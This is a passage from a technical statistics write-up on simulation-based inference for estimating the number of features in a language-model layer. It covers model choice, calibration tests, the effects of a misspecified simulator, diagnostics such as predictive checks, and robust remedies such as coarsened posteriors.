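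One could then refine the result with SAE statistics by drawing perhaps 200 settings from the posterior based on direct statistics, training an SAE at each, and applying regression adjustment. This would take 50–67 GPU-hours with 16,384 features and about 1,600 with a million. With 200 settings, the adjustment can use only a few SAE statistics, so it would be best to choose ones that respond to parameters the direct statistics leave uncertain.

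Another option is to train every SAE on less data, including the one for the real layer. Training 10,000 SAEs with 16,384 features each on ten million activations apiece would take roughly 125–170 GPU-hours in total. However, badly undertrained SAEs may carry little information about $\theta$.

### Comparing types of simulator

ABC also seems to offer an easy way to tell which type of simulator fits better, such as one with hierarchical features or one with clustered, mutually exclusive features. One picks a simulator at random for each draw, applies the usual tolerance, and takes each simulator's share of the kept draws as its posterior probability.

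Robert, Cornuet and colleagues (2011), in *Lack of confidence in ABC model choice*, showed that these probabilities can be badly wrong, however many simulations one runs. The Bayes factor is the ratio of the probabilities that two models give to the data, averaged over their priors. ABC approximates a Bayes factor $B_{12}^{s}$ based only on the statistics. Even if the statistics contain everything the data reveal about the parameters of each model, the Bayes factor for the full data is

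$$B_{12}(y)=\frac{g_1(y)}{g_2(y)}\,B_{12}^{s}(y),$$

where $g_i(y)$ is the probability of the full data under model $i$ once the statistics are known. The ratio can be arbitrarily large or small, and ABC provides no information about it.

Suppose, for example, that we want to know whether four counts come from a Poisson or a geometric distribution. Their total is enough to estimate the parameter of either distribution. The counts 5, 5, 5, 5 and the counts 20, 0, 0, 0 both total 20, so ABC based on the total gives the same answer for both. But the ratio $g_1/g_2$ favours the Poisson distribution by 19 to 1 for the first set, and the geometric distribution by about 600 million to 1 for the second.

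Marin, Pillai and colleagues (2011), in *Relevant statistics for Bayesian model choice*, worked out when ABC selects the right model as the data grow. Essentially, the wrong model must be unable to reproduce the true average values of the statistics at any parameter setting. They compared a normal distribution with a Laplace distribution of the same variance, which has a sharper peak and heavier tails. ABC couldn't distinguish them using only the mean, median and variance, because both models can match all three. It succeeded with the median absolute deviation, which is about 0.67 for the normal distribution and 0.49 for the Laplace. When both models can match the statistics, ABC tends to favour the simpler one whether or not it is true.

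Hierarchy and clustering both lower the participation ratio, so that statistic alone isn't enough to tell them apart. One can test whether a larger set of statistics is enough by simulating data with one simulator and fitting the other to it. If the fit reproduces every statistic, the set doesn't distinguish them either.

*Likelihood-free Model Choice* (2015) describes a partial remedy in which each model's probability is estimated first and those estimates become the summary statistics for ABC. This compresses many statistics well, but it can't restore information they left out. It seems safer to estimate $N$ separately with each type of simulator and report all the results.

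### Testing the calibration

The correct posterior for a simulator like this one is unknown, but simulation-based calibration can test whether the algorithm's uncertainty is about right on average. Each repetition draws a parameter setting from the prior, simulates a data set from it, and runs the inference as if the setting were unknown. It then takes, say, 99 draws from the resulting posterior and counts how many have a smaller $N$ than the true one. Over many repetitions, every count from 0 to 99 should be equally common. Too many counts near 0 and 99 mean that the posteriors are too narrow, and too many near 50 mean that the posteriors are too wide. A steady rise in frequency towards one end indicates bias.

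This test checks each parameter separately, so a posterior could pass with the right spread for $N$ and for L0 but the wrong relationship between them. Expected coverage tests check all the parameters together, by testing whether regions with a stated posterior probability of 90% contain the true setting 90% of the time.

Both tests require hundreds of separate inferences. This is easy with NPE, because the trained network performs each one almost instantly, but synthetic likelihood would need a long MCMC run for each.

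Passing these tests doesn't mean that the data are informative. Deistler and colleagues point out that a network that always returns the prior, whatever the statistics, also passes. For the log-uniform prior between 1,000 and a million, that network's 90% interval would run from about 1,400 to 710,000 and contain the true $N$ exactly 90% of the time.

The NPE loss on new simulated data can detect this failure. For $\log_{10} N$ alone, a network that returns the prior has a loss of $\ln 3$, or 1.10. A network that typically gave normal posteriors with a correct standard deviation of 0.2 (a factor of 1.6 in $N$) would have a loss of $-0.19$. The loss should be reported alongside the calibration results because it measures how informative the statistics are about $N$ across the prior.

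Errors can also cancel in the average coverage. If 90% intervals contain the true value 99% of the time in two thirds of the test data sets and 72% in the rest, the average is still 90%. A simple check is to group the data sets by their estimated $N$ and calculate the coverage in each group. Grouping by the true $N$ would be a mistake, since even a perfect posterior needn't have 90% coverage at every true value. More elaborate tests examine calibration at the observed statistics. They need more simulations, and those that train another neural network can introduce new errors.

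All of these tests use data from the simulator, so they can't reveal whether the simulator resembles a real layer.

### Counting factors and identifying learning rules

Psychologists use factor analysis to explain the correlations between questionnaire items by a small number of unobserved traits, called factors. For decades, they have used simulations to estimate how many factors to include. One standard method, parallel analysis, generates random data sets of the same size as the real one, but with uncorrelated items. It then counts how many eigenvalues of the real correlation matrix exceed the corresponding averages in the random data.

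The "factor forest", which David Goretzko developed with Markus Bühner, is much closer to SBI. As Goretzko (2020) explains in *Factor Retention Revised*, they simulated 500,000 data sets with one to eight factors and calculated 181 statistics for each. They then trained a model made of many decision trees to predict the number of factors. On new simulated data, it was more accurate overall than the established methods:

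| Method | All conditions | One factor | Two factors | Four factors | Six factors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factor forest | 92.9% | 99.7% | 95.9% | 90.6% | 85.0% |
| Empirical Kaiser criterion (reference eigenvalues from a formula) | 88.4% | 99.9% | 95.6% | 82.6% | 75.0% |
| Parallel analysis | 82.5% | 77.0% | 90.2% | 86.0% | 76.6% |

After Goretzko and Bühner tuned the model and added other methods' estimates to its inputs, it reached 99.3% accuracy on new data. *Determining the Number of Attributes in Cognitive Diagnosis Modeling* notes that the factor forest's most influential statistics were two measures of inequality applied to the correlations. Traditional methods rely mainly on eigenvalues, so this is a good reason to give the algorithm many candidate statistics, even ones without an obvious link to the count.

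The accuracy itself doesn't carry over to feature counts. The simulated questionnaires had at least three items per factor, whereas a layer in superposition has more features than dimensions. Parallel analysis could never find more than 768 features in a layer of width 768, because there are only 768 eigenvalues. The factor forest could output only eight different factor counts.

In *The comparison data forest*, Goretzko and Ruscio (2023) warn that a trained model may work poorly on data that differ from its training data. Their alternative simulates new data for each real data set, using populations with different numbers of factors that reproduce the observed correlations as closely as possible. It was about 86% accurate, slightly better than an older method based on similar simulations. The two methods agreed in 82% of cases and were right in 96.6% of those cases. Running two inference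 algorithms on the same layer could provide a similar check.

At least one study has used neural networks as the simulator. In *Identifying Learning Rules From Neural Network Observables*, Nayebi, Srivastava and colleagues (2020) studied which measurements would reveal how a brain learns. They trained 1,056 artificial networks with four different learning rules and recorded simple statistics of each layer during training, such as the average, variance and kurtosis of its weights or activations. A classifier trained on these statistics hardly ever confused one rule with another, while guessing would be right 25% of the time. Statistics of activations were more robust than statistics of weights when the researchers added noise or recorded only some of the units.

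When tested on kinds of networks left out of its training, the classifier did almost as well on new architectures but less well on some new tasks, especially when it was trained on large networks and tested on small ones that had learned from simpler images. A similar test for feature counts would be to train the inference network on simulated layers with random directions and test it on layers with learned directions.

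## What a wrong simulator does to the estimate

If the simulator doesn't resemble real layers, an algorithm can pass every calibration test and still give a badly wrong feature count. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso call their benchmark a "controlled lower-bound test" because an SAE design that fails when features are linear directions by construction is unlikely to work on a real model. Their generator only has to be easier than reality, whereas SBI needs a simulator that resembles reality, at least in the statistics it compares.

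### When no setting matches

Let $b(\theta)$ be the expected values of the statistics at setting $\theta$, and $b_\star$ their expected values for the real data. The simulator is misspecified for these statistics if

$$\epsilon^* = \inf_{\theta} d\big(b_\star, b(\theta)\big) > 0,$$

where $d$ is a distance. In other words, even the best setting leaves a gap, and recording more inputs doesn't close it.

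A simulator can be wrong about the activations without being misspecified in this sense. Some of these mismatches are harmless, such as the missing alignment of outliers with individual neurons, but a simulator can also match every statistic at the wrong parameter values. Frazier, Robert and Rousseau (2017) note in *Model Misspecification in ABC* that misspecification is more likely when there are more statistics than parameters. The proposed $\theta$ has eight entries and only four direct statistics, so a fit could match all four exactly and still have the wrong parameter values.

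When no setting matches, rejection ABC with a suitable tolerance settles on the one that comes closest as the data grow. This is the pseudo-true value,

$$\theta_\star = \arg\min_{\theta}\, d\big(b_\star, b(\theta)\big).$$

If the simulator is wrong, the estimate of $\theta$ generally depends on the choice of distance and statistics, whereas every sensible distance leads to the same value if the simulator is correct and the statistics identify $\theta$.

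Suppose the simulator is simplified so that features have strength 1 and fire independently, and L0 is the only unknown. The mean squared length of its activations is then L0, and their excess kurtosis along random directions is $3/L_0$. The "real" layer is the running example with the benchmark's correlations, which has an L0 of 34, a mean squared length of 34 and an excess kurtosis of 0.40. Matching the mean squared length gives an L0 of 34, while matching the kurtosis gives 7.5. With ordinary Euclidean distance, the length dominates because its values are larger, so the pseudo-true L0 is 34. Taking logarithms of both statistics first changes the pseudo-true L0 to 16, which matches neither statistic. Giving the kurtosis more weight moves it towards 7.5.

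### One wrong model, four algorithms

The choice of algorithm matters too, as Kelly and colleagues show with an example from *Robust Approximate Bayesian Inference with Synthetic Likelihood* (2019). They fit a moving-average model,

$$y_t = w_t + \theta\, w_{t-1},$$

in which the shocks $w_t$ are independent standard normal numbers and $\theta$ lies between −1 and 1. The data actually come from a stochastic-volatility model, which produces uncorrelated values whose typical size drifts over time. The two statistics are the variance of the series and the autocovariance between neighbouring values. The moving-average model has expected statistics of $(1+\theta^2,\ \theta)$, while the real process has about $(0.0007,\ 0)$. No value of $\theta$ gives a variance below 1, so the model is misspecified.

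ABC with Euclidean distance minimizes $(1+\theta^2-0.0007)^2+\theta^2$, which gives $\theta=0$. This estimate is sensible because the real data have no autocorrelation either.

Synthetic likelihood measures the gap relative to how much the simulated statistics vary:

$$\big(b_\star-b(\theta)\big)^{\top}\,\Sigma(\theta)^{-1}\,\big(b_\star-b(\theta)\big).$$

*Synthetic likelihood in misspecified models* (Frazier, Nott and Drovandi, 2021) gives formulas for $\Sigma(\theta)$, which can be evaluated for 100 observations. At $\theta=0$, the simulated variance averages 1 with a standard deviation of 0.14, so the real value is about 7.1 standard deviations away. At $\theta=1$, the simulated statistics average 2 and 1, which is further from the real values in absolute terms. But they vary more between simulations and tend to rise and fall together, so the combined gap is only 6.3 standard deviations.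 The combined gap is the same at $\theta=-1$. The synthetic likelihood is therefore about 50 times higher at either end of the range than at zero, and more data would increase this ratio. In Kelly and colleagues' run, the posterior had several peaks and concentrated away from zero.

The simulated statistics are approximately normal here, so neural likelihood estimation (NLE) approximates much the same likelihood, and its posterior moved to the boundary.

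NPE did well and gave a posterior around zero, even though it was extrapolating, since its training data contained no variance near 0.0007. It probably succeeded because the autocovariance is close to $\theta$ in the training data, so a network that relies mainly on the autocovariance would return a value near zero. Kelly and colleagues write that it is hard to predict how NPE and NLE will behave in such cases, and that theory for neural methods under misspecification is still lacking.

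The problem can go unnoticed in small samples. Frazier, Nott and Drovandi also used a milder mismatch, with an expected variance of about 0.56. The synthetic-likelihood posterior had a single peak around zero with 100 observations but two well-separated peaks with 1,000. When they fixed the observed variance at 0.01, the posterior went to the boundary. With the variance fixed at 0.10 or 0.25, it had two interior peaks; at 0.50, it was flat around zero; and at 0.75 or 0.99, it looked roughly normal.

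Something similar could happen with activations. If no setting matched the real layer, synthetic likelihood could favour a steep power law simply because it makes the statistics noisier. Chance overlaps matter most when a few features account for most of the firing, as they do under a steep power law.

### Intervals and adjustments

Frazier, Robert and Rousseau proved that rejection ABC converges to the pseudo-true value if the tolerance approaches $\epsilon^*$ from above. With a stricter tolerance, only unusual simulations are accepted. Parameter settings with noisier statistics produce more of these, so the posterior can concentrate around a different value. In practice, people often keep the closest 1% of draws, which always yields a posterior, even when the match is poor.

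The width of the posterior is also misleading. With a correct simulator, it typically shrinks as $n^{-1/2}$, where $n$ is the number of observations. With a wrong simulator and a tolerance very close to $\epsilon^*$, it shrinks as $n^{-1/4}$, so halving it takes 16 times as much data instead of four. The posterior's limiting shape also isn't normal in this case, and a 95% interval can contain the pseudo-true value much more or less than 95% of the time.

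Regression adjustment, which corrects the kept draws for not matching exactly, makes matters worse. The correction is proportional to the gap between simulated and observed statistics. With a correct simulator, this gap vanishes as the tolerance shrinks. With a wrong one, it never does, and the adjusted draws converge to

$$\tilde\theta_\star = \theta_\star - \beta^{\top}\big(b(\theta_\star)-b_\star\big),$$

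where $\beta$ is the regression slope. This value no longer minimises the distance and may even lie outside the range that the prior allows. In the toy run with features in one dimension, the slope of $\ln N$ on the variance was 48.7. If the simulated variance always stayed 0.05 below the real one, an adjustment with that slope would multiply $N$ by about 11.

Frazier, Robert and Rousseau tested the effect on a simple problem. The model assumed normal data with an unknown mean and a variance of 1, but the real variance was 1, 2 or 3. The statistics were the sample mean and variance of 100 observations. The table shows how often the 95% interval contained the true mean:

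| Real variance | Rejection ABC | With regression adjustment |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (correct model) | 98% | 94% |
| 2 | 96% | 72% |
| 3 | 91% | 46% |

The adjusted intervals had an average length of 0.38 in all three cases, although the sample mean is less precise when the variance is higher. This explains only part of the drop in coverage, because with a variance of 3, intervals of this length centred on the sample mean would still contain the true mean about 73% of the time. The shift in the adjusted draws accounts for most of the rest. An adjustment based on neural networks did no better, with coverage of 42%.

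The earlier proposal to refine a feature count with SAE statistics relies on regression adjustment, so it has the same weakness. Switching to non-Bayesian confidence sets doesn't easily fix the problem either. The usual method tests each setting and keeps those it can't reject, but Tomaselli, Ventura and Wasserman (2025), in *Robust Simulation Based Inference*, point out that this isn't valid under misspecification, because every setting is false.

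### Counts that grow with the data

The most worrying result for an estimate of $N$ comes from mixture models, which assume that each data point belongs to one of $k$ groups and that the values within each group follow a standard distribution, such as the normal. Biologists use them to estimate how many types of cell a sample contains. If the assumed distribution is exactly right, the posterior for $k$ concentrates on the true number as the amount of data grows.

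Cai, Campbell and Broderick (2020), in *Finite mixture models do not reliably learn the number of components*, proved that this property fails if the assumed distribution is even slightly wrong. The posterior probability of any particular $k$ then falls to zero as the amount of data grows, so the estimate increases without limit. Their theorem requires that mixtures with enough components can approximate the real distribution arbitrarily closely. It also requires some mild technical conditions, which normal distributions satisfy.

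The proof uses the fact that, with enough data, the posterior concentrates on mixtures very close to the real distribution. Mixtures with at most $k$ components can't get arbitrarily close to it, because their limit would also have at most $k$ components, and no finite mixture equals the real distribution. The posterior therefore eventually rules out any fixed $k$.

For example, suppose one group really follows a Laplace distribution. Two normal components with the same centre and different widths fit its sharp peak and heavy tails better than one, and three fit better still. The improvement is enough to justify an extra component only in a large sample.

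Cai and colleagues confirmed this with samples of 50 to 10,000 points. When the data came from one or two normal groups, the posterior settled on the right number of groups. When the groups followed Laplace distributions, it kept moving to higher numbers as the sample grew. The same happened when only 1% of the data came from a Laplace distribution. On gene-expression data from mouse brain cells, the model gave the accepted number of clusters with 100 cells, but gave more and more clusters as the sample grew towards 3,008 cells.

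If the prior has an upper limit, the posterior typically piles up there. This makes it harder to interpret the check recommended earlier, rerunning the analysis with a different limit on $N$. If the estimate moves with the limit, the data may provide only a lower bound, or the simulator may be wrong and the extra features may be compensating for its errors. In the second case, even the lower bound is unreliable.

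#### From mixtures to features

A layer's activation is a sum of many features, whereas a point in a mixture belongs to one group. *Robust Model Selection for Discovery of Latent Mechanistic Processes* (Li, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) describes the same problem for additive models. In one example, each pixel of an aerial image mixes light from several materials. The reference answer had five materials, but BIC, a standard likelihood-based criterion, chose seven, and the sixth was just a different shade of grass. Parallel analysis chose three.

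Cancer researchers use additive models to count the processes that cause mutations, each of which leaves a characteristic pattern called a signature. The standard model assumes that mutation counts follow a Poisson distribution, but real counts often vary more than that. In simulations with five true signatures, *Model selection and robust inference of mutational signatures* (2022) found that the more the counts varied, the more two likelihood-based criteria overestimated the number of signatures. The extra signatures accounted for noise that the Poisson model did not include.

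Misspecification can also lower the count. In *Compressive Bayesian non-negative matrix factorization for mutational signatures analysis* (2024), two methods strongly overestimated the number of signatures when mutation counts varied more than the model assumed, but another underestimated it. Overestimates can have other causes. On Li, Nguyen and colleagues' simulated mutation data, BIC chose the largest number of signatures considered even when the model was correct.

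With SBI, a fixed error in the estimate of $N$ seems more likely than unlimited growth. Cai and colleagues' theorem concerns a posterior that uses all the data, so every small misfit eventually affects the estimate. ABC with a fixed list of statistics is unaffected by any misfit that those statistics don't measure. As the data grow, its estimate settles on a pseudo-true $N$, which may be badly wrong. The growth could return if one kept adding more detailed statistics as the data grew, such as results from ever wider SAEs.

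The simulator is also less flexible than a mixture model. It draws directions at random and ties all firing probabilities to one power law, so it can't place extra features exactly where the fit is poor, as a model with freely chosen directions and firing patterns could.

### How real activations differ from the simulator

#### Circles and curves

The simulator gives every feature a single direction, but *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024) reports that language models represent days of the week and months of the year in circles. At many layers, the circle lay in the two directions along which the models' representations of these words varied most. The paper presents evidence that models use the circles to complete prompts such as "Two days from Monday is", although GPT-2 has the circles and can't complete such prompts correctly.

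Seven points on a circle can fit the additive model. They could be seven mutually exclusive features whose directions happen to form a ring, as the months did in Prieto and colleagues' toy network, which had only ordinary linear features. The simulator's assumption fails if the network being studied also uses the positions between the points.

*Spokes, not a Ring* (2026) revisits the weekday circle in Llama-3.1-8B, using 6,720 prompts that express different degrees of confidence in two days, such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday". These prompts can help show whether the model uses the whole circle or represents each day as a separate feature. In the first case, a prompt divided between Monday and Wednesday could produce an activation on the arc between them. In the second, the activation should be a weighted sum of the two days' features, which lies inside the circle.

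#### Dense components

The simulator's features are sparse, but real layers also have components that are active nearly all the time or extremely strong. These include the massive activations Delisle and Tan measured and the position latents Gao and colleagues found in GPT-2 small. The simulator also has no residual term for noise or other unmodelled structure, which the additive model of Shi and colleagues allows for.

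Dense components can push the estimate of $N$ either way. Suppose a share $w$ of the variance is Gaussian noise, spread evenly over all directions. It adds nothing to the fourth cumulants or the average cubed dot product, but it does add to the variance by which one divides them. The kurtosis therefore falls by a factor of $(1-w)^2$ and the scaled cubed dot product by $(1-w)^3$. Putting these into the formulas for independent features gives

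$$\hat L_0 = \frac{L_0}{(1-w)^2},\qquad \hat N = \frac{N}{1-w}.$$

If such noise made up 20% of the variance, the estimate of L0 would be 56% too high and the estimate of $N$ 25% too high. Gao and colleagues expected even very wide SAEs to leave about that much of the variance unexplained in GPT-4. A single dense, skewed direction has the opposite effect. In the earlier example, the term it added to the cubed dot product was about 150 times as large as the signal, which would make $N$ look far too small.

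#### Structure across layers and positions

In a transformer, the architecture behind most language models, each layer adds its output to a running total, so neighbouring layers share much of their content. A simulator of one layer is compatible with this, but it can't represent a feature spread over several layers, and adding up separate estimates for all the layers would count many features repeatedly. There is less evidence about this than about circles or dense components.

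The simulator also draws every input independently, whereas neighbouring words in a text share a topic. A million activations from a few long documents therefore contain less information than a million simulated ones, and a posterior computed as if the activations were independent will be too narrow.

### Covering a circle with directions

A wrong assumption about features can inflate $N$. Suppose, for example, that a layer represents the time of year as a position on a circle of radius 1, with all positions equally likely. Most people would call this one feature. The additive model can reproduce it exactly with four features that form two opposite pairs, but only if their strengths are tightly linked, and the simulator has no setting for such a link.

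The alternative is to cover the circle with $k$ evenly spaced directions, each of which represents a short arc. If only the nearest direction fires, with the best possible strength, the share of the circle's variance that it misses is

$$U(k)=\frac12\left(1-\frac{\sin(2\pi/k)}{2\pi/k}\right)\approx\frac{\pi^2}{3k^2}.$$

| Directions $k$ | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variance missed | 18% | 5.0% | 1.3% | 0.3% |

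Doubling the number of directions cuts the error to about a quarter but never removes it. Michaud and colleagues saw this gradual improvement when they trained SAEs on points from a circle. The loss kept falling until the SAEs had dozens of latents.

In a real layer, interference from other features blurs the position on the circle, which limits how many directions are worth adding. In the running example, the interference along any direction has a standard deviation of about 0.21. If it is treated as Gaussian noise, then by a rough estimate the circular feature must fire about 100 times before the data begin to support a true circle over 10 directions with a constant strength of 1, several thousand times for 15 directions, and a few million for 20. The fitted count therefore grows with the amount of data, as in a mixture model, but slowly.

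If a fifth of the 16,384 features in the running example were circles, a method that could place directions freely and used about 15 for each circle would count roughly 62,000 features.

The simulator can't arrange directions in a circle, because its clustering parameter produces only positive overlaps. The error is much smaller with the direct statistics. Opposite points on a circle cancel in the average cubed dot product, so the circular features add nothing to it, and the average falls by a fifth. The kurtosis along random directions doesn't change. With these values, the formulas for independent features give an $N$ of about 20,500, which is 25% too high.

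## How practitioners detect and handle a wrong simulator

An error like the one from circular features can go unnoticed because the simulator may still match every statistic used in the fit. To detect such errors, practitioners need more statistics than parameters, or statistics that the fit didn't use.

### Predictive checks

Deistler and colleagues recommend a prior predictive check before training any inference network. The practitioner simulates data at settings drawn from the prior, plots a histogram of each statistic, and checks that each statistic's value on the real data falls inside its histogram.

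This check can miss combinations of values that the simulator cannot produce. In the earlier example of a simplified simulator with L0 as its only unknown, the real layer had a mean squared length of 34 and an excess kurtosis of 0.40. If L0 ranges from 5 to 500, both values lie inside their histograms. But no value of L0 produces both, because a mean squared length of 34 implies an excess kurtosis of 0.088. A more thorough check is to train a density estimator on the simulated statistics and evaluate it at the real ones. If the density there is far lower than at the simulated points, the simulator is probably misspecified.

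A posterior predictive check comes after the fit:

1. Draw a few hundred settings from the posterior.
2. Simulate a data set at each one.
3. Compute statistics that the fit didn't use.
4. See where the real values fall among the simulated ones.

Fitting the simplified simulator to the length alone gives a perfect match with an L0 of 34, but the fitted simulator predicts a kurtosis of 0.088 instead of 0.40. Checking only the length would miss this error, because the algorithm tunes the settings to match it.

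Deistler and colleagues note that a failed check can also mean that the inference network had too few training simulations. Passing doesn't prove that the posterior is right either, because a posterior that has collapsed onto the best-fitting setting can also pass. When several held-out statistics are checked, some failures are also due to chance. With ten independent statistics, at least one will fall outside its 95% range 40% of the time even when the simulator is correct.

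### Warning signs in the ABC output

Frazier and colleagues propose two diagnostics that reuse the simulations from rejection ABC. The first is based on how the share of accepted draws falls as the tolerance $\epsilon$ shrinks. If the simulator is correct, with $k$ parameters and at least $k$ statistics, the share is roughly proportional to $\epsilon^k$. With a wrong simulator, the share drops to almost nothing once $\epsilon$ is smaller than the gap between simulated and observed statistics that remains at the best parameter setting. Practitioners can therefore plot the share against $\epsilon^k$ and look for a bend.

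They tried this on their example with normally distributed data, in which the model assumes a variance of 1. With 25,000 simulations and 100 tolerances, the line was fairly straight when the data's actual variance was up to about 1.33, and clearly curved above that. To judge how much curvature counts as a bend, one can draw the same plot for simulated data sets treated as real.

The plot would be hard to read for activations. With eight parameters, reducing the accepted share from 10% to 0.1% shrinks the tolerance by a factor of only 1.8, and a bend would be hard to see over so small a range.

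Their other diagnostic relies on the fact that rejection ABC and regression adjustment settle on different values when the simulator is wrong:

1. Run both methods on the real data and record the difference between their posterior means.
2. Simulate 100 data sets at one plausible setting and record the same difference for each.
3. Suspect the simulator if the real difference exceeds 95% of the simulated ones.

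In the normal example, this detected the error 96% of the time when the real variance was 2, and 99% of the time when it was 3. Comparing the posteriors' second and third moments instead of their means gave detection rates of 91% and 97%. In step 2, simulating at a mean of 2 instead of 1 lowered those last two rates to 83% and 92%.

This diagnostic would suit the earlier proposal to refine a feature count with SAE statistics, which already uses regression adjustment. Frazier and colleagues also offer a safer version of the adjustment. Instead of moving each draw towards the observed statistics, it moves them towards $\hat\eta$, the average statistics of data simulated at the rejection-ABC posterior mean:

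$$\breve\theta_i=\theta_i+\hat\beta^{\top}(\hat\eta-s_i).$$

For real variances of 1, 2 and 3, its 95% intervals contained the true mean 94%, 80% and 71% of the time, which is better than the ordinary adjustment when the simulator is wrong. But the observed statistics now affect the result only by determining which draws are accepted. If one kept all 200 settings in the SAE stage, the real layer's SAE would not affect the result.

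### Comparing whole data sets

Kelly and colleagues describe several tests that compare the real and simulated data more broadly. Gutmann and colleagues (2018) trained a classifier on part of the data to tell real from simulated observations, then measured its accuracy on the rest. Accuracy near 50% means the classifier can't tell them apart, and high accuracy suggests the simulator is wrong.

Another option is the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). It uses a kernel $k(x,y)$, a function that is large when two observations are similar:

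$$\text{MMD}^2=E[k(x,x')]+E[k(y,y')]-2E[k(x,y)],$$

where $x$ and $x'$ are simulated and $y$ and $y'$ are real. It is zero if the two distributions are the same and, for common kernels, positive otherwise. Schmitt and colleagues (2024) estimated from simulations how large the value must be to indicate misspecification.

Both tests need adjusting before they work on raw activations. Two simulated layers with the same $\theta$ have different random directions, so a good classifier could tell them apart even though the simulator is correct by construction. A fair test compares the accuracy or MMD for a real and a simulated layer with the values for many pairs of simulated layers. Randomly rotating the real activations first would also help, because otherwise the classifier might detect only that outliers line up with individual neurons, which is irrelevant to the feature count.

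A goodness-of-fit test asks whether the best setting $\hat\theta$ leaves a larger gap than chance would explain. The standard version in indirect inference uses

$$J=\big(s_{\rm obs}-b(\hat\theta)\big)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}\big(s_{\rm obs}-b(\hat\theta)\big),$$

where $\Sigma$ is the covariance of the gap due to sampling noise. If the simulator is correct and $\hat\theta$ minimises $J$, then $J$ follows a chi-squared distribution in large samples, with as many degrees of freedom as there are statistics in excess of parameters. With twelve statistics and eight parameters, a $J$ above 9.5 would be significant at the 5% level. With four statistics and eight parameters, there is nothing to test.

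With millions of activations, these tests will reject almost any simulator because even trivial mismatches become statistically significant. It is more useful to report the size of each mismatch and how much correcting it changes the feature count.

### Leaving out statistics

The simplest remedy is to drop a statistic that the simulator can't match. Kelly and colleagues point out that one could drop the variance in the moving-average example, and the autocovariance alone gives the sensible answer of zero.

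This works if the dropped statistic is irrelevant to the question, which may be hard to know. With the simplified simulator, dropping the kurtosis gives an L0 of 34 and dropping the length gives 7.5, and the fit is perfect either way. If the simulator's error is that it ignores correlations, 34 is right. But a layer with independent features of strength 2.1 and an L0 of 7.5 would have the same length and kurtosis. Choosing between the two estimates requires other evidence, such as how often SAE latents fire together.

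Huang and colleagues (2023) let a neural network learn which statistics to use. A summary network $S_\psi$ computes the statistics, and training minimises the usual NPE loss plus a penalty on the difference between simulated and real ones:

$$E\big[-\log q_\phi(\theta\mid S_\psi(x))\big]+\lambda\,\text{MMD}^2\big(S_\psi(x),S_\psi(y)\big).$$

A larger $\lambda$ makes the statistics more robust but less informative. A network that always outputs the same number has an MMD of zero, but its output contains no information about $\theta$. Losing information this way is a danger when there is only one layer to analyse, because simulated statistics that depend on $N$ must vary across the prior, while the real layer provides a single value. A strong penalty would therefore train the network to discard information about $N$.

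### Adding an error term

One can instead keep every statistic and let the model include a mismatch for each one:

$$s_{\rm obs}=s(x)+\Gamma.$$

The adjustment parameters $\Gamma$ have a prior concentrated near zero, and the algorithm infers them together with $\theta$. *Robust Approximate Bayesian Inference with Synthetic Likelihood* measures them in standard deviations of the simulated statistics and gives each a Laplace prior, which peaks sharply at zero but has heavy tails.

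This makes large mismatches less decisive. In the moving-average example, the mismatch at $\theta=0$ is 7.1 standard deviations, which a normal distribution makes about 90 billion times less likely than a perfect match. Under Kelly and colleagues' default prior (scale 0.5), it is only about 67,000 times less likely, so noisier settings gain much less of an advantage. In their runs, the posterior moved back towards zero. A variant that inflates the variances of the statistics instead of shifting their means also worked, as did a version for neural likelihood estimation that Kelly and others published in 2024. *Robust Approximate Bayesian Computation* (2020) extends the approach to rejection ABC and regression adjustment.

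Ward and colleagues (2022) adapted neural posterior estimation (NPE) to handle a wrong simulator. Their method assumes that each observed statistic either has almost no error or may have a very large one. After training, it samples corrected statistics that are plausible under both the simulator and this error model, and passes them to the trained network. It also returns, for each statistic, the probability that the simulator is wrong about it.

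A major advantage of adjustment parameters is that they help identify which statistics the simulator can't match. If the simulator can match the statistics, the posteriors of the adjustment parameters stay close to the prior. In the moving-average example, the posterior of the adjustment parameter for the variance moved clearly away from the prior, correctly identifying the variance as the source of the mismatch.

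But an adjustment can also remove information about $\theta$. If the algorithm attributes an unexpected cubed dot product to simulator error, little evidence about $N$ remains. The choice of what to adjust also depends on sampling noise. For the length of 34 and kurtosis of 0.40, by a rough estimate, the method would probably adjust the kurtosis and return an L0 near 34, because the length would need an adjustment about four times as large, measured in standard deviations. It would do so even for the layer with an L0 of 7.5.

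#### The tolerance as model error

Wilkinson (2013) showed that ABC, when it accepts every simulation whose statistics fall within a tolerance $\epsilon$ of the real ones, is exact Bayesian inference if the real statistics equal the simulated ones plus an error that is equally likely to lie anywhere within that tolerance. Practitioners can therefore set $\epsilon$ to the error they expect the simulator to make, rather than making it as small as their computing budget allows.

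For example, suppose we think the simulator's kurtosis and scaled cubed dot product each have an independent error with a standard deviation of about 20%. In the formulas for independent features, $\log N$ depends on the difference between their logarithms, so the two errors alone give $N$ an uncertainty of about a factor of 1.3, however many activations we record. The posterior then correctly stops narrowing at some point, but its final width depends on the 20%, which is a guess.

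### Changing the loss

Generalised Bayesian inference replaces the log-likelihood with another loss $L$ and a weight $w$:

$$p(\theta\mid y)\propto p(\theta)\exp\Big(-w\sum_i L(y_i,\theta)\Big).$$

Ordinary Bayesian inference is the case where $L$ is the negative log-likelihood and $w=1$. A smaller $w$ makes the posterior wider, but Kelly and colleagues report that this was ineffective or even harmful with likelihoods estimated from simulations. Reducing $w$ can't move the posterior's peak, so it can't correct a synthetic likelihood that peaks in the wrong place.

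Changing the loss $L$ can help. In the moving-average example, ABC with the full data and MMD as its distance gave a posterior tightly centred on zero, while Kullback–Leibler divergence gave a broader one. Legramanti and colleagues (2025) also found that MMD did best in a comparison with contaminated data. But the loss determines which wrong setting counts as best. For activations, the loss would also have to compare quantities that don't depend on the individual directions, such as lengths and dot products.

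#### The coarsened posterior

Miller and Dunson's method in *Robust Bayesian inference via coarsening* (2015) addresses the problem of counts that grow with the data. The ordinary posterior conditions on the model having produced exactly the observed data. The coarsened posterior conditions only on the model having produced something close to it:

$$p\big(\theta\mid d(\text{model's data},\ \text{observed data})<R\big).$$

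For a suitable distance and an exponential prior on $R$, one can approximate this by raising the likelihood to a power:

$$p(\theta)\prod_{i=1}^{n}p(y_i\mid\theta)^{\zeta},\qquad \zeta=\frac{\alpha}{\alpha+n}.$$

The data then carry the weight of $n\zeta$ observations, which never exceeds $\alpha$. With an $\alpha$ of 1,000, even a million observations carry the weight of about 999, so small misfits can't keep increasing the estimated number of components.

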